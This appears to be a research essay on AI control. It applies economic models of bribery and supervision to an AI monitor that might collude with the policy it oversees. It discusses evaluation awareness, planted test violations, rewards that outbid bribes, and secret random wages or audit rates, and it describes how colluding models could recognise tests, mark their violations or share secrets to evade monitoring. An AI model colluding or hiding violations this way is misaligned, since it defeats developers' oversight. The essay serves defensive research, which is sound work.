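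The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognised tests better. A Singapore laboratory found that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

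System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's testing, usually measure instead how often a model mentions without prompting that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that this model often understood the precise purpose of such tests.

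These rates are a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Direct questions give something closer to an upper limit, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this limit depends on the model answering honestly, and Li and colleagues did not test whether it did. A colluding monitor would have a reason to pretend that it could not tell. A developer with access to the model's internal workings can also check for signs of recognition there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models, and for every model the classifiers separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

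The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and Casper and Mindermann make it a research priority to develop tests that models cannot distinguish from real settings. The report also cautions that AI systems do not consistently show this and related abilities in deployment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness, a model's broader ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, "highly contested". It attributes the weak evidence to immature evaluation methods and does not conclude that the risk is low.

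### Telling planted violations from real ones

These studies compare tests with ordinary use, most of which contains no violation, but a colluding monitor has to distinguish planted violations from real ones. Li and colleagues included some real misbehaviour by coding agents, but their main scores combine it with ordinary work.

The monitor's task could be harder than the one in these studies. The setting often reveals that a test is artificial, for example through an invented company or an unlikely request. A violation planted in a real batch has a real setting, so the monitor can judge only from the violation itself. However, a colluding policy could help the monitor by marking its own violation, and the models in these studies had no such help.

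Suppose the measured AUROC scores did carry over, and the monitor rates how real each violation looks, with the ratings for planted and real violations following bell curves of equal width. If the monitor had to catch all 100 planted violations, it could collude successfully about 4% of the time with an AUROC of 0.76 and about 12% with 0.89. A monitor that could not tell planted violations from real ones and judged each task separately would succeed 0.4% of the time. Even an imperfect ability to recognise tests would therefore help colluders considerably, though it would not make the tests useless.

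If people or a different AI model write the planted violations, a monitor may be able to distinguish them from the policy's work by style alone. In a comparison of transcripts from real use, Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it appeared, and they traced this effect mainly to the model's style. To remove this stylistic clue, a designer who catches a real violation could reuse it as a test in a later batch. It would keep the policy's style and perhaps even its secret mark.

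The designer can also revise its tests to make them more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated safety tests, in which one AI model invents a scenario for another. Before each step, the model running the test drafted several versions of that step, a copy of the model under test criticised them, and the most realistic version went into the test. Each tested model then compared a finished test with a real conversation and picked the one that seemed more realistic. Four models picked the test in 1% to 14% of pairs before the revisions and in 6% to 26% afterwards, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

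The revisions helped, but the tests remained easy to recognise. They also drifted away from the behaviour the researchers wanted to test, because more realistic scenarios were often less direct. If this method is used on a colluding monitor, a copy of the monitor could give bad advice and leave in the clues that the monitor uses to recognise tests.

Good results on planted tests may therefore mean that the monitor is honest and accurate, or only that it recognises the tests. Even a monitor that isn't colluding with the policy might catch every planted flaw but miss unfamiliar ones, because it has learned the designer's habits.

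Random audits occasionally find unreported violations, which can help tell these cases apart. Such a find is stronger evidence of collusion if the monitor has done well on the tests. Suppose it has missed only 2% of planted violations, while a colluding monitor would hide every real one. A real violation is then 50 times as likely to go unreported if the monitor is colluding than if it is honest and equally good at finding real violations. One find would raise the designer's estimate of the chance of collusion from 10% to 85%. The find might instead mean that real violations are harder to spot than planted ones, but in that case too the designer should stop relying on the test results.

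## Rewarding the monitor more than a bribe would

A monitor that hides violations in return for a favour may start reporting them if the designer offers it more than the favour is worth. Economists have studied how rewards compete with bribes since at least 1985, when *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole) presented a three-level model. The principal at the top corresponds to the designer, the supervisor in the middle to the monitor, and the agent at the bottom to the policy. One of Tirole's examples is a restaurant owner, a head waiter and a waiter.

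### How hidden payments can make a monitor useless

In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer checks a sample. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If no one can make secret payments, the owner can give the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves him no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the engineer finds more faults.

If the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the two will choose whatever brings them the most pay in total. If their total pay falls as the engineer reports more faults, he will report few. If it rises, the worker can take less care and give him more faults to report. Either way, the owner learns nothing useful and would do better not to hire the engineer. The result is this extreme because the owner has no other information. An owner who later saw some sign of the parts' quality could make the engineer's pay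 depend on it.

Tirole argues that bribes are usually favours, because money leaves evidence. For example, workers can do a foreman a favour by keeping the peace in his workshop, and defence contractors can hire the civil servants who once oversaw them. Even if the principal notices the favour, it may have an innocent explanation, such as the contractor hiring the civil servant for their talent.

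### Evidence that the monitor can hide but not forge

Tirole published a fuller model in 1986, which Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. Each job is either easy or hard. The agent learns which, then chooses how much effort to make. The principal sees only the output, which depends on both difficulty and effort, so it cannot tell an easy job done lazily from a hard job done well. The supervisor cannot see the effort but sometimes finds proof of whether the job was easy or hard. This proof is *hard evidence*, meaning that the supervisor can withhold it but cannot invent it.

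Suppose each unit of effort adds one unit of output, and an easy job adds another 12. Effort of a costs the policy a²/72. Full effort is 36, the point where one more unit would cost as much as it produced, and it costs 18. Full effort on a hard job produces 36 units, but on an easy job the policy can produce the same output with an effort of 24, which costs only 8. If the designer pays 18 for 36 units, a policy with an easy job can pretend the job is hard and keep the difference of 10. To get full effort on easy jobs, the designer has to pay the policy a bonus of 10 on top of the 18 that the effort costs.

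If the monitor proves that a job is easy, the designer no longer has to pay the bonus. The policy therefore gains 10 if the monitor hides the proof.

### The reward that defeats a bribe

Let G be what the policy gains from silence, and k the share of a bribe's value that reaches the monitor. The policy will pay at most G, so the most the monitor can receive for its silence is k × G. If the designer pays it R for reporting the evidence, no bribe is worthwhile for both of them when

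R ≥ k × G

If the gain is 10 and 60% of the bribe's value reaches the monitor, the reward must be at least 6. At exactly 6 the monitor might be indifferent, but a slightly larger reward would make it prefer the reward to the bribe.

Tirole's 1986 model assumes that a bribe loses no value when it is paid, so k is 1 and the reward has to be 10. Later models often use a lower k because favours are an inefficient way to pay someone. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) criticises this practice because such models usually assume the loss without explaining it.

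The designer can also make bribery harder. Tirole suggests forbidding payments between supervisor and agent and rotating supervisors between jobs, since people who work together for a long time have more chances to return favours. If these measures reduced k to 30%, a reward of 3 would be enough.

### Why the designer can plan for no bribes

In Tirole's model, tolerating bribery is never cheaper for the designer than preventing it, because the designer can replace any contract that leads to bribes with one that gives the same results without them.

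Suppose the designer pays the monitor nothing extra for evidence, and the policy gives up 8 of its bonus of 10 to keep the monitor quiet. The monitor receives 4.8, and the policy keeps 2. The designer could instead pay them the same amounts when the monitor reports the evidence. The policy would then gain only 8 from the monitor's silence, of which 4.8 could reach the monitor, so a bribe would no longer be worthwhile. The designer would pay 6.8 instead of 10 and would also learn that the job was easy. The designer can therefore consider only *collusion-proof* contracts, those under which no side contract is worthwhile. The cheapest one here pays the monitor 6 for the evidence and gives the policy no bonus.

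The argument can fail if some monitors would refuse a bribe anyway and the designer cannot tell which. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues point out that the designer does better to allow some collusion if the monitor is likely enough to be honest. In the example, a reward costs 6 each time the monitor finds evidence, even if the monitor is honest. Without the reward, the designer loses 10, but only if the monitor takes the bribe. The reward is worth paying only if the chance of a corrupt monitor is above 60%. If the hidden evidence concerned a violation costing the designer 100, this threshold would fall to 6%.

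### What it costs to prevent bribery

A collusion-proof contract requires the designer to reward the monitor and to accept weaker incentives for the policy. If the designer asks for less effort on hard jobs, a policy with an easy job gains less by pretending the job is hard, so both the policy's bonus and the monitor's reward can be smaller.

Suppose there are 100 jobs, half of them easy, and the monitor finds proof that 40 of the 50 easy ones are easy. For simplicity, it never finds proof that a job is hard. If the designer asks for full effort, it pays a bonus of 10 on each of the ten easy jobs without proof and a reward of 6 on each of the other 40, or 340 in total. If the designer asks for an effort of 30 on hard jobs, the bonus falls to 8 and the reward to 4.8. Bonuses and rewards then total 272, and the designer loses another 25 from the weaker effort, for a total of 297. The table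 gives the best level of effort in three situations and the designer's total loss in each, relative to knowing which jobs are easy.

| | Effort on hard jobs | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 24 | 400 |
| Monitor that never takes bribes | 33.6 | 96 |
| Monitor that would take bribes, with the reward | 27.8 | 294 |

The possibility of bribery triples the designer's loss, although nobody pays a bribe. The monitor is still worth having if its salary is below 106.

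These figures assume that the designer cannot cut the monitor's salary to offset the rewards. If it can, and the monitor cares only about its average pay, preventing collusion costs nothing. In Tirole's model, the supervisor is risk-averse and demands extra pay for an uncertain income. Mookherjee explains that the cost of collusion grows with the supervisor's risk aversion. If the supervisor will not accept any risk, the principal cannot reward it for evidence and has to remove the agent's bonus, so the agent makes little effort. Such a supervisor may still be useful because it can prove that a job is hard, which the agent also wants the principal to know.

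The cost also depends on what the monitor examines. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) finds that the possibility of collusion adds no cost when the supervisor monitors effort and its evidence is hard. A designer might get a similar advantage by accepting a program only with a machine-checked proof that it is safe, because the policy would then gain nothing from the monitor's silence. But many useful programs have no such proof, and a monitor could demand a favour for passing on any proofs that do exist.

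### Penalties and the price of silence

When the hidden evidence is of a violation, the policy's gain from the monitor's silence includes the penalty it avoids. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for an undetected violation and −49 for a detected one, silence is worth 50 to the policy once the monitor has found the violation. If 60% of a bribe's value reaches the monitor, the reward must be at least 30 to guarantee a report.

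A much smaller reward can prevent the violation in the first place, because the bribe itself works like a fine. With a reward of R, the policy has to give up at least R/k to buy silence. If the monitor notices a violation with probability q, the policy expects to lose at least q × R/k, which outweighs its gain g from an undetected violation when

R ≥ k × g / q

The smaller reward is only 0.75 for a monitor that notices 80% of violations. Doubling the penalty would roughly double the reward that guarantees a report but leave the smaller one unchanged. For a monitor that notices only 2% of violations, the two rewards are the same. The smaller reward is therefore useful only with a fairly skilled monitor and a policy that a loss of this size can deter.

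### Reports that nobody can verify

Evidence is *soft* if the monitor can make any claim but cannot prove it. A suspicion score is soft evidence, whereas a failing test that exposes a flaw in a program is hard evidence.

A reward for soft reports encourages false alarms, as does a bonus for reporting mismatches in Rahman's restaurant. The designer can again pay only when an audit confirms the report, which in effect turns soft evidence into hard evidence. If the designer can audit only a random quarter of the reports, it has to pay 24 for each confirmed violation to keep the average reward at 6.

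Faure-Grimaud and colleagues analyse soft evidence without audits. In their model, the supervisor and the agent both see a clue about the agent's production costs. If the two do not collude, the principal can ask each what they saw and punish them if their answers differ. Colluders can defeat this check by agreeing on a false answer.

If the supervisor and the agent collude, the supervisor's report is worthless when the supervisor also knows the agent's true cost. The clue has no effect on what the work costs, so the two will always report whichever clue brings them more pay in total. The principal therefore has to pay the same for every clue and gains nothing from the report. The report has some value if the agent keeps its cost secret, because the supervisor then has to bargain without knowing how much the agent stands to gain. As in Tirole's model, the principal has to pay the supervisor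 at least as much as the bribe, and can recover some of that expense by making the supervisor's pay uncertain.

A more accurate supervisor can therefore be worse for the principal. The supervisor's report is worthless if the clue is pure noise, and also if the clue reveals the agent's cost perfectly, because the two colluders then have no secrets from each other. The principal does best with a clue of intermediate accuracy. This is a reason for caution about using a monitor that has all the policy's information, such as a copy of the same model with the same access. Soft reports from such a monitor would add nothing to random audits, as in the joint game, even though the colluders here have different objectives and need bribes to cooperate.

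Some models give less pessimistic results. Chiou's *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* examines a 1999 result by the economist Sandeep Baliga, in which the principal does equally well with hard and soft evidence once it has ruled out collusion. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues note that in Baliga's model some value is lost whenever the colluders compensate each other. The value of soft reports may therefore depend on k, which would be hard for a designer to measure.

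The designer can also offer the policy a way to confess. Mookherjee describes a scheme by Alberto Motta in which the agent may report on itself, and the principal then does without the supervisor. The scheme completely solves the collusion problem in the models Motta considers, even with soft evidence, as long as the agent and supervisor decide whether to accept the principal's contracts before they can collude. When Mookherjee wrote, nobody had worked out what happens if they can collude on that decision too.

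### Deals made before the monitor looks

In the cases so far, the policy bribes the monitor to hide something it has already found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look at all.

Such a deal can be cheaper for the policy because the monitor also saves the cost of looking. Suppose that looking costs the monitor c and produces evidence with probability p, and that the two make the deal before either knows whether the job is easy. By looking, the monitor expects to gain p × R − c. The policy expects to gain p × G if the monitor does not look, and a share k of this can reach the monitor. The monitor therefore refuses the deal if p × R − c ≥ k × p × G, or

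R ≥ k × G + c / p

In the earlier example, the monitor finds evidence on 40 of 100 jobs, so p is 0.4. If looking costs 1, the reward has to rise from 6 to 8.5. If looking cost only 0.1 and produced evidence 90% of the time, a reward of 6.11 would be enough.

Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore early deals if the supervisor is likely to find evidence at a low cost. Otherwise, the principal has to widen the gap between what it pays for evidence and what it pays for an empty report. An earlier version, Bac and Küçükşenel (2005), adds that under some conditions the principal can ignore late deals instead. In the illustration, a reward of 8.5 prevents both early and late deals.

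An AI monitor could keep such a bargain by reading the policy's work less carefully than it should. The monitor's training might penalize the long reasoning that careful reading requires, in which case a designer could make early deals less attractive by removing that penalty.

### What a reward means for an AI monitor

The closest thing to R for an AI monitor is a training signal, a number that makes the behaviour it follows more or less likely. A reward of 6 means that training scores an honest report 6 points higher than silence. The designer can raise this number to 60 without spending anything, and does not have to pay the monitor a salary or compensate it for risk. This removes much of what makes collusion expensive to prevent in Tirole's model.

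However, designers can reward an honest report only when they know the truth, usually because they planted the violation or audited the work. The reward also stops when training ends. A monitor trained to report may keep doing so out of something like habit, but the condition R ≥ k × G assumes that the monitor compares two offers, and it is uncertain whether a trained model does this.

The designer cannot easily calculate how large a reward the monitor needs to outweigh a bribe. In principal-supervisor-agent models, money gives all three parties a common scale, but nobody knows how many points of training reward match a favour from another AI system. The designer could plant violations and raise the reward until the monitor reports all of them, but this would show that the reward is large enough for real violations only if the policy would offer as large a bribe to hide a planted violation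 as a real one.

A bribe could be anything the policy does that improves the monitor's training score. Tirole's faulty-parts example shows how the designer might supply such a bribe by mistake. If the monitor is rewarded for every violation it reports, the policy can commit extra minor violations for it to find, in return for silence about a serious one. The designer can avoid this by rewarding the monitor for the share of planted violations it catches, since the policy cannot add to those.

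Moving supervisors between jobs may also work less well with AI systems. A new foreman has no history with the workers, but a second copy of the same monitor will probably respond to the policy's offers just as the first did.

None of these rewards addresses shared-goal collusion. If the monitor itself values the violation's success at W, it stays silent unless

R ≥ k × G + W

A larger training reward may not help, because a monitor that recognises planted violations can earn it in full by reporting only those.

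## Keeping colluders uncertain about each other

When a bribe is worth more to the monitor than the designer's reward, the policy and the monitor can both gain from a deal, but they still have to agree on the size of the bribe. The calculations so far assumed that they would, because each knew what the other stood to gain and lose. A policy that doesn't know how much the monitor would lose by hiding a violation may offer too little, and the monitor then reports the violation. Or it may offer so much that the bribe outweighs what the policy gains from the violation.

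Ordinary trades can fail in the same way. A seller may be willing to accept £250,000 for a house that a buyer values at £300,000, but if the buyer doesn't know the seller's minimum and bids £240,000 in the hope of a bargain, there may be no sale. In 1997, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort applied this idea to colluders who already have secrets from each other. In later models, the designer can create such secrets.

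### A secret wage for the monitor

In Ortner and Chassang (2017), *Making Corruption Harder*, the policy gains π from a violation but loses a larger amount, k, if the monitor reports it. Here k is a penalty, not the share of a bribe that reaches the monitor. The monitor always knows whether a violation occurred and can destroy the proof in return for a bribe. The designer detects a false report with probability q, in which case the monitor loses its wage w. For an AI monitor, w could be anything it would lose if caught lying, such as its continued use.

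Hiding a violation costs the monitor q × w on average, so it accepts any larger bribe. If the policy knows the wage, it offers just over q × w and keeps the rest of its gain. To make the violation unprofitable, the designer has to raise q × w to π, which requires a wage of

w = π / q

For example, if π = 1, k = 2 and q = 0.25, the wage is 4. If the two could not collude, the designer could deter the violation without paying a wage, because the policy would lose more from an honest report than it gained from the violation.

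Now suppose the designer draws each monitor's wage at random and tells only that monitor. Half of the monitors get 4 and half get nothing, so the average wage is 2. The policy knows these odds but not which wage its monitor has. A tiny bribe wins over only the monitors without a wage, so the policy gains 1 half the time. The other half of the time, the monitor reports the policy, which ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. A bribe just above 1 wins over every monitor but uses up the whole gain. Neither offer makes the violation worthwhile, and the designer has halved its wage bill.

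More than two wage levels can reduce the cost further. A policy that offers a bribe b always gains π, and it pays b if the monitor accepts or k if the monitor refuses. Its expected payoff is therefore

π − k + (k − b) × P(q × w < b)

where P is the probability that the monitor accepts. The violation does not pay if, for every bribe between 0 and π,

P(q × w < b) ≤ (k − π) / (k − b)

This limits how many monitors can have low wages. The designer wants wages to be as low as possible, so it uses the limit in full. Replacing b with q × w gives the share of monitors whose wage is at most w:

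F(w) = (k − π) / (k − q × w), for w between 0 and π/q

In the example, half of the monitors get nothing, two-thirds get at most 2, and 80% get at most 3. The policy breaks even whatever it offers. A bribe of 0.5, for instance, wins over two-thirds of the monitors, which gives 1 − 2 + 1.5 × 2/3 = 0. The average wage is

(π / q) × [1 − ((k − π) / π) × ln(k / (k − π))]

or 4 × (1 − ln 2) ≈ 1.23 in the example, less than a third of the fixed wage.

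Ortner and Chassang compare the two-wage version to an elite class of monitors who are harder to corrupt. In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. A contractor who knew that some inspectors were police officers, but not which ones, would have had to risk arrest or offer more than most inspectors required.

The monitor's decision depends only on q × w, so the designer can keep the wage fixed and vary q instead. Suppose a monitor loses 4 if caught lying, and the designer audits some of the work that monitors report as clean. A uniform audit rate of 25% takes 250 audits per 1,000 clean reports. Auditing half of the monitors at 25% and the others not at all takes 125, and the best distribution takes about 77. Each monitor must know its own rate without the policy knowing it. This version probably suits AI developers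 better, since audits take staff time while a larger training reward takes almost no resources. Ortner and Chassang also consider it fairer to human monitors, because extra scrutiny does not lower an honest monitor's pay.

### When randomising helps the policy

In the example, monitors differ only in their wages. Real monitors may also differ in how reluctant they are to take a bribe, which the policy can't see either. Adding a second source of uncertainty can then make bribery easier.

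Suppose the policy offers each monitor a bribe worth 1 more than the monitor expects to lose by accepting it, and a quarter of monitors accept. The designer then randomly raises the expected loss by 1 for half of the monitors and lowers it by 1 for the other half, so the margin between bribe and expected loss becomes 0 or 2. If no monitor accepts at a margin of 0 and every monitor accepts at a margin of 2, half of them now take the bribe, twice as many as before. But if 70% had accepted at the original margin, the same change would have reduced acceptance to 50%.

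Ortner and Chassang turn this into a general condition. For a given wage budget, random wages are best if the cumulative distribution of reluctance is strictly concave between 0 and k, meaning low levels of reluctance are more common than high ones. A fixed wage is best if the distribution is strictly convex over that range, meaning high levels are more common. For other distributions, some randomness helps if the policy's best bribe under a fixed wage is at most half of k.

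A designer is unlikely to know how reluctance to take bribes varies among its monitors, and it can't tell from the total number of reports whether a new wage scheme works, because reports may fall when there are fewer violations or when more monitors take bribes. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing monitors whose wages already differ under a single scheme. Suppose monitors with wages of 0, 2 and 4 report violations on 1%, 3% and 8% of tasks. Moving some monitors from the middle wage to the other two in equal numbers would leave the average wage unchanged. If policies went on behaving as before, the monitors who moved would report violations on an average of 4.5% of tasks instead of 3%. More of them would be refusing bribes, which makes violations less attractive, so a small move of this kind reduces violations. If monitors with a wage of 4 reported violations on only 4% of tasks, the average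 after the move would be 2.5%, and the designer should move wages towards the middle instead.

This test works only for small changes, because policies eventually adjust their bribes. It also assumes that the change itself doesn't make monitors more willing to take bribes, as it might if people found random wages unfair.

### Secret numbers for both sides

Random wages deter the violation but not the bribe, since half of the monitors in the example would hide a violation for almost nothing. If the monitor sometimes finds incriminating evidence even when the policy has tried to comply, the policy always gains by offering at least a small bribe, as Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) point out in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*. Their mechanism is designed to stop the bribe itself.

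In their example, Dave expects a profit of £10m from building a hotel. Anne, an auditor, may find evidence that the hotel would harm local wildlife. She can destroy this evidence but can't fabricate it. Ray, the regulator, wants to see any evidence she finds. Dave corresponds to the policy, Anne to the monitor and Ray to the designer. Ray could offer Anne £10.1m for the evidence, which is more than Dave could afford to pay her, but Ray would have to pay that much every time she found evidence.

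A coin toss already reduces the cost. Ray tosses a coin and shows only Anne the result. If she hands over the evidence, Ray pays her £5m on heads and pays Dave £10m on tails, an average of £7.5m. Dave then can't gain by offering Anne money to destroy the evidence. If he offers less than £5m, she accepts only on tails, when he would have received £10m by letting the evidence come out. If he offers £5m or more, she accepts either way, but he keeps at most £5m, which is what he could expect without a deal.

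Stapenhurst and Clausen reduce the cost further with a game that resembles poker. Ray secretly gives Anne and Dave a random number each, between 0 and 1. If the evidence comes out, he pays £10.1m to a player whose number is at least twice the other's. Each player wins a quarter of the time and half the time nobody wins, so Ray pays £5.05m on average. If Anne finds nothing or hides what she found, he pays nothing.

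Anne and Dave could do much better by destroying the evidence and sharing the £10m. Suppose they consider an equal split, which both must accept. A player with the number 1 wins half the time, so refusing is worth £5.05m on average, slightly more than the £5m from the split. Refusing is also worth more than the split for players with any other number above about 0.99, so they refuse too.

For a player with exactly 0.99, their answer matters only if the other player accepts, which happens only if that player's number is below 0.99. Against those numbers, 0.99 wins half the time, so refusing is again worth £5.05m. The cutoff falls to about 0.98, and the same argument applies to the highest remaining numbers until nobody accepts.

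Economists call this a lemons problem, after George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market, where a seller's eagerness to sell suggests that the car is bad. Here, a player who wants the split probably has a low number, which gives the other player a good chance of winning the prize.

The argument assumes that both players follow it to the end. With a prize of £10.1m, the cutoff takes 70 rounds of reasoning to fall to 0.5. Rauhut and Junker suggest that people think only a few steps ahead, and such players would usually accept the split. A larger prize of £12.5m would bring the cutoff below 0.5 in four rounds, but it would raise Ray's average cost to £6.25m.

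### How an arbitrator restores the deal

Anne and Dave may have options besides accepting or refusing a fixed split. Stapenhurst and Clausen imagine a criminal organisation that can enforce any agreement between them. It pays each of them £1m and asks for their numbers. If one of them has a winning number, it tells Anne to reveal the evidence, and the winner keeps the prize. If neither does, it tells her to destroy the evidence and takes the whole £10m.

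Neither player gains by lying, because falsely claiming a winning number causes the evidence to be revealed but wins nothing, and hiding a winning number means giving up the prize. Anne and Dave each receive £3.525m on average, compared with £2.525m if they refused every deal, and the arbitrator makes £3m.

The arbitrator succeeds because the two numbers show whether anyone will win. Ray can prevent this by drawing a third number, y, at random between 0 and 1 and keeping it secret until the evidence is out. A player now wins if y times its own number is at least the other player's number. Half the time nobody wins, as before, so the average cost is still £5.05m. But the arbitrator can no longer tell whether revealing the evidence would bring a prize.

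Under the same agreement, a player with a low number would now claim to have the highest one. This would make the arbitrator more likely to release the evidence, which gives the player some chance of winning. If the evidence is hidden, the arbitrator keeps everything. To get honest answers, the arbitrator would have to share its profit. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that the necessary payments exceed what the arbitrator earns from hiding evidence, whatever agreement it proposes. They also prove that if Ray can pay prizes but not impose fines, any mechanism that blocks every such agreement costs at least half the value of the deal.

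The table gives the lowest possible average cost of blocking a £10m deal, ignoring the small bonus that breaks ties.

| Who receives secret information | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody | £10m |
| One player, who gets one of two messages | £7.5m |
| One player, who gets one of any number of messages | £6.3m |
| Both players | £5m |
| The policy and four monitors | £2m |

The last row follows from a general result that the cost falls to 1/n of the deal's value when there are n players, including the policy. Every player must agree before the evidence can disappear, and the player with the highest number is the hardest to persuade. The result assumes that either all the monitors have the evidence or none do. Stapenhurst and Clausen leave open how to pay monitors when only some of them find the evidence.

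Fines could make the mechanism much cheaper. If Ray could fine one player £90m, the cost of blocking the deal would fall to £1m. An earlier paper, *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018), shows that secrets created by the designer can completely remove the effect of collusion, but Stapenhurst and Clausen note that its scheme relies on unlimited rewards and punishments.

### Paying the policy without encouraging violations

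A mechanism that sometimes pays Dave when evidence against him comes out also weakens his reason to avoid producing that evidence. Suppose he can protect the wildlife at a cost of £2m, which reduces the chance that Anne finds evidence from 35% to 10%. In this version of Stapenhurst and Clausen's example, approval of the hotel is worth £10.1m. If Dave receives £2.525m on average when the evidence comes out, protecting the wildlife is worth 0.25 × (10.1 − 2.525) = £1.89m to him. That is less than the £2m cost, so he doesn't do it.

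Ray can fix this by tilting the random draws towards Anne. If he lowers Dave's average prize to £2.1m, protecting the wildlife is worth 0.25 × 8 = £2m, just enough to cover its cost. Anne's average prize rises to about £2.99m, and the total rises to £5.09m, only 1% more than before. Ray can tilt the draws the other way if Anne can fabricate evidence and a large prize would tempt her to.

### Hiding what the monitor reported

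A policy may threaten the monitor instead of bribing it, for example by promising to sabotage the monitor's work if it reports a violation. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a policy that sees whether the designer intervenes but not what the monitor reported.

If the designer intervenes only after the monitor reports a violation, any intervention reveals that the monitor made a report. The policy can therefore keep the monitor silent by threatening severe retaliation for every intervention, and it never has to carry out the threat.

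The designer can make the policy's threat of retaliation harder to sustain by also intervening after some clean reports. An intervention then no longer proves that the monitor flagged the policy, so to keep its threat credible, the policy has to retaliate after every intervention, even when the monitor's report was clean.

One of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples shows how much blurring this takes. The policy gains 5 from a violation, loses 10 from an intervention, and loses 20 for each unit of harm it inflicts on the monitor. If there is a violation, the monitor gains 4 from an intervention it asked for and 1 from an intervention it didn't ask for.

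Let λ be the chance of an intervention after a reported violation, divided by the chance after a clean report. With a threat of harm r, the monitor is better off silent if λ × (4 − r) < 1 − r, so the policy has to threaten at least

r = (4λ − 1) / (λ − 1)

The higher λ is, the more strongly an intervention suggests that the monitor reported a violation, and the less harm the policy has to threaten. Silencing the monitor is worthwhile for the policy when λ is above about 9.7. The designer therefore keeps λ at about 9.7 by intervening after 50% of reported violations and 50%/9.7 ≈ 5.2% of clean reports. If the monitor reports the violation, the policy loses 5 on average, which cancels its gain. To silence the monitor, the policy would have to threaten about 4.3 units of harm. It would then lose 10 directly and 87 through retaliation at each intervention, for an average loss of 5.2% × 97 ≈ 5.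 The policy therefore gains nothing from the violation whether or not it silences the monitor.

If the designer acted on all reported violations instead of half, it would have to intervene after 10.3% of clean reports to keep λ at 9.7. The policy is honest in equilibrium, so every intervention follows a clean report, and the number of interventions would double. Acting on half of the reported violations still means intervening about 52 times in 1,000 honest tasks.

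In this example, an intervention does not hurt an honest policy. If it did, for instance because the developer suspended the policy during each investigation, extra interventions could make honesty less attractive and so increase violations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also warn that blurring can protect a malicious monitor that makes false accusations.

They suggest lowering λ until monitors start reporting violations, then raising both intervention rates in proportion until the reports decline. The number of violations can't be inferred from the number of reports under a single pair of rates, because silence may result from honesty or fear. But if λ stays the same, a change in reports can only come from a change in the policies' behaviour. If the share of policies that monitors report falls from 12% to 4%, the share committing violations has fallen by at least eight percentage points.

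The designer can also blur the reports themselves by having a computer record some reports of no wrongdoing as complaints. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested this in telephone surveys that asked workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by their supervisors (2,245 workers took part, according to VoxDev). Compared with direct questions, blurring raised the reported rate of physical harassment from 1.5% to about 5.9%, sexual harassment from 1.8% to about 6.7%, and threats from 9.9% to about 14.4%.

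The researchers can exclude the artificial complaints from these rates because they know how often the computer adds them. Suppose it turns 20% of "no" answers into "yes". If 24.7% of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share is (24.7% − 20%)/80%, or about 5.9%. The experiment supports the idea that people report more when nobody can hold a particular answer against them. It provides less evidence about AI monitors, which may not respond to threats as employees do.

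### Could AI colluders share their secrets?

None of these papers is about AI systems, but their assumptions indicate where a policy and monitor might defeat the mechanisms, especially if the two are copies of one model or have the same goal.

Random wages and the poker game both work only if players can't prove what they know. If Anne could prove to Dave that her number was low, they could agree on a split. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest giving players a deck of fake cards, so that showing a card proves nothing. Ortner and Chassang note that a monitor with a low wage gains by pretending to have a high one, because it can then demand a larger bribe. An AI developer could let the monitor produce convincing copies of any secret message. The developer shouldn't attach a digital signature that the monitor could pass on, because the signature would normally also prove to the policy that the message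 was genuine.

If the policy and monitor are copies of one model, the policy may also have learned anything that training taught the monitor, including how much the monitor values its reward and how reluctant it is to collude. To keep the policy uncertain about the monitor, the designer would have to create a secret after training and store it where only the monitor can read it. Fresh random numbers and audit rates could work, but a secret that is part of the model could not.

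The poker game also requires players to look at their numbers before they decide. If they could commit not to look, no player would know they had a high number, and the unravelling would never start. A developer can put a number in an AI system's input but can't easily make the system take it into account. Copies may find it especially easy to ignore the numbers. If each expects the other to follow the same rule, they may compare always accepting the split, which gives each £5m, with always refusing, which gives each £2.525m on average. The unravelling argument assumes that each player treats the other's rule as fixed, which a copy might not do.

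Each player also has to keep their own prize and value it separately from the other's. If Anne and Dave cared only about their combined payoff, they would compare £10m from the deal with £5.05m from the prizes and accept the deal whatever their numbers were. Ray would have to pay more than £10m on average to outbid the deal, so secrecy would save him nothing. The same applies to a policy and monitor that care only about their total training reward.

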